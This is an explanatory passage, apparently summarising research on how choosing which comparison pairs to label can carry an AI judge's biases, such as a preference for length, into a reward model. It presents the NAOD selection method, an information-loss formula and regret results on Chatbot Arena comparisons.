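Suppose people don't care about the length of a response, but an AI judge picks the longer response 60% of the time for maths prompts and 40% of the time for casual chat. In a random sample with equal numbers of each, these errors cancel and the judge picks the longer response half the time. If a selection rule takes 80% of its pairs from maths, the judge picks the longer response 56% of the time. A reward model with a single weight for length then learns a weight of ln(0.56/0.44) ≈ 0.24 in favour of longer responses, even though people have no such preference. Collecting more labels in the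 same way makes this estimate more certain without correcting it.

Let $\delta(z)$ be the judge's probability of choosing the first response in pair $z$ minus a human's probability of choosing it, and let $X(z)$ be the difference in reward features. The relevant bias is the average of $\delta(z)X(z)$ over the *selected* pairs. Checking the judge on a random sample does not ensure that this average is zero after selection. Selection could reduce the bias by chance, but ordinary selection rules do nothing to make that happen.

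The proposed correction, *nuisance-adjusted optimal design* (NAOD), models the judge's bias alongside the human reward:

$$P(\text{human picks the first})=\sigma(\theta^\top X),\qquad P(\text{judge picks the first})=\sigma(\theta^\top X+a^\top W).$$

The features *W* describe how the judge tends to differ from people. NAOD learns these features from earlier pairs that both had labelled, and estimates the weights θ and *a* from the new labels. With one feature of each kind, the information that the judge's labels give about the human reward is

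$$I_{\text{eff}}=A-\frac{C^2}{D}.$$

Here *A* is the information the comparisons would give if the bias were known, *D* is the information about the bias, and *C* measures how much the two overlap. In the length example, *W* is +1 for maths and −1 for chat. An even split between maths and chat gives *C* = 0, so no information is lost. An 80/20 split loses 36% of the information, and a sample with only maths loses all of it, because the judge's preference for long answers then cannot be distinguished from a human one. NAOD chooses pairs that keep this loss small, and gives most weight to the parts of the reward that affect the policy.

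Du and colleagues tested NAOD on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They used 17 AI judges, with 32 to 512 new human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels per run. They measured regret as the loss relative to a policy based on a reward fitted to earlier human choices.

| Selection rule | Regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
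| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82 |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.10 |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22 |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.19 |
| NAOD without the bias adjustment | 2.81 | 58.21 |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27 |

All the rules used the same final method of estimating the reward and the bias, so the differences come from the choice of pairs. Removing the bias adjustment from NAOD's selection rule raised its regret by 41%. But D-optimal design, which doesn't separate out information about the judge's bias, achieved about five-sixths of NAOD's improvement over random selection. The entropy rule did worse than collecting no new labels. Despite its lower regret, NAOD predicted human choices only 0.05 percentage points better than random selection. The experiment fitted small reward models and didn't train a language model.

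NAOD also needs enough earlier human labels to learn how the judge errs. The Chatbot Arena test used 8,575 pairs that both people and the judges had already labelled, far more than the number of new human labels in any run. In a simulation with 960 new human labels and 960 new judge labels, NAOD did worse than the version without the bias adjustment when there were few earlier pairs, about as well with 960, and better with 1,920.
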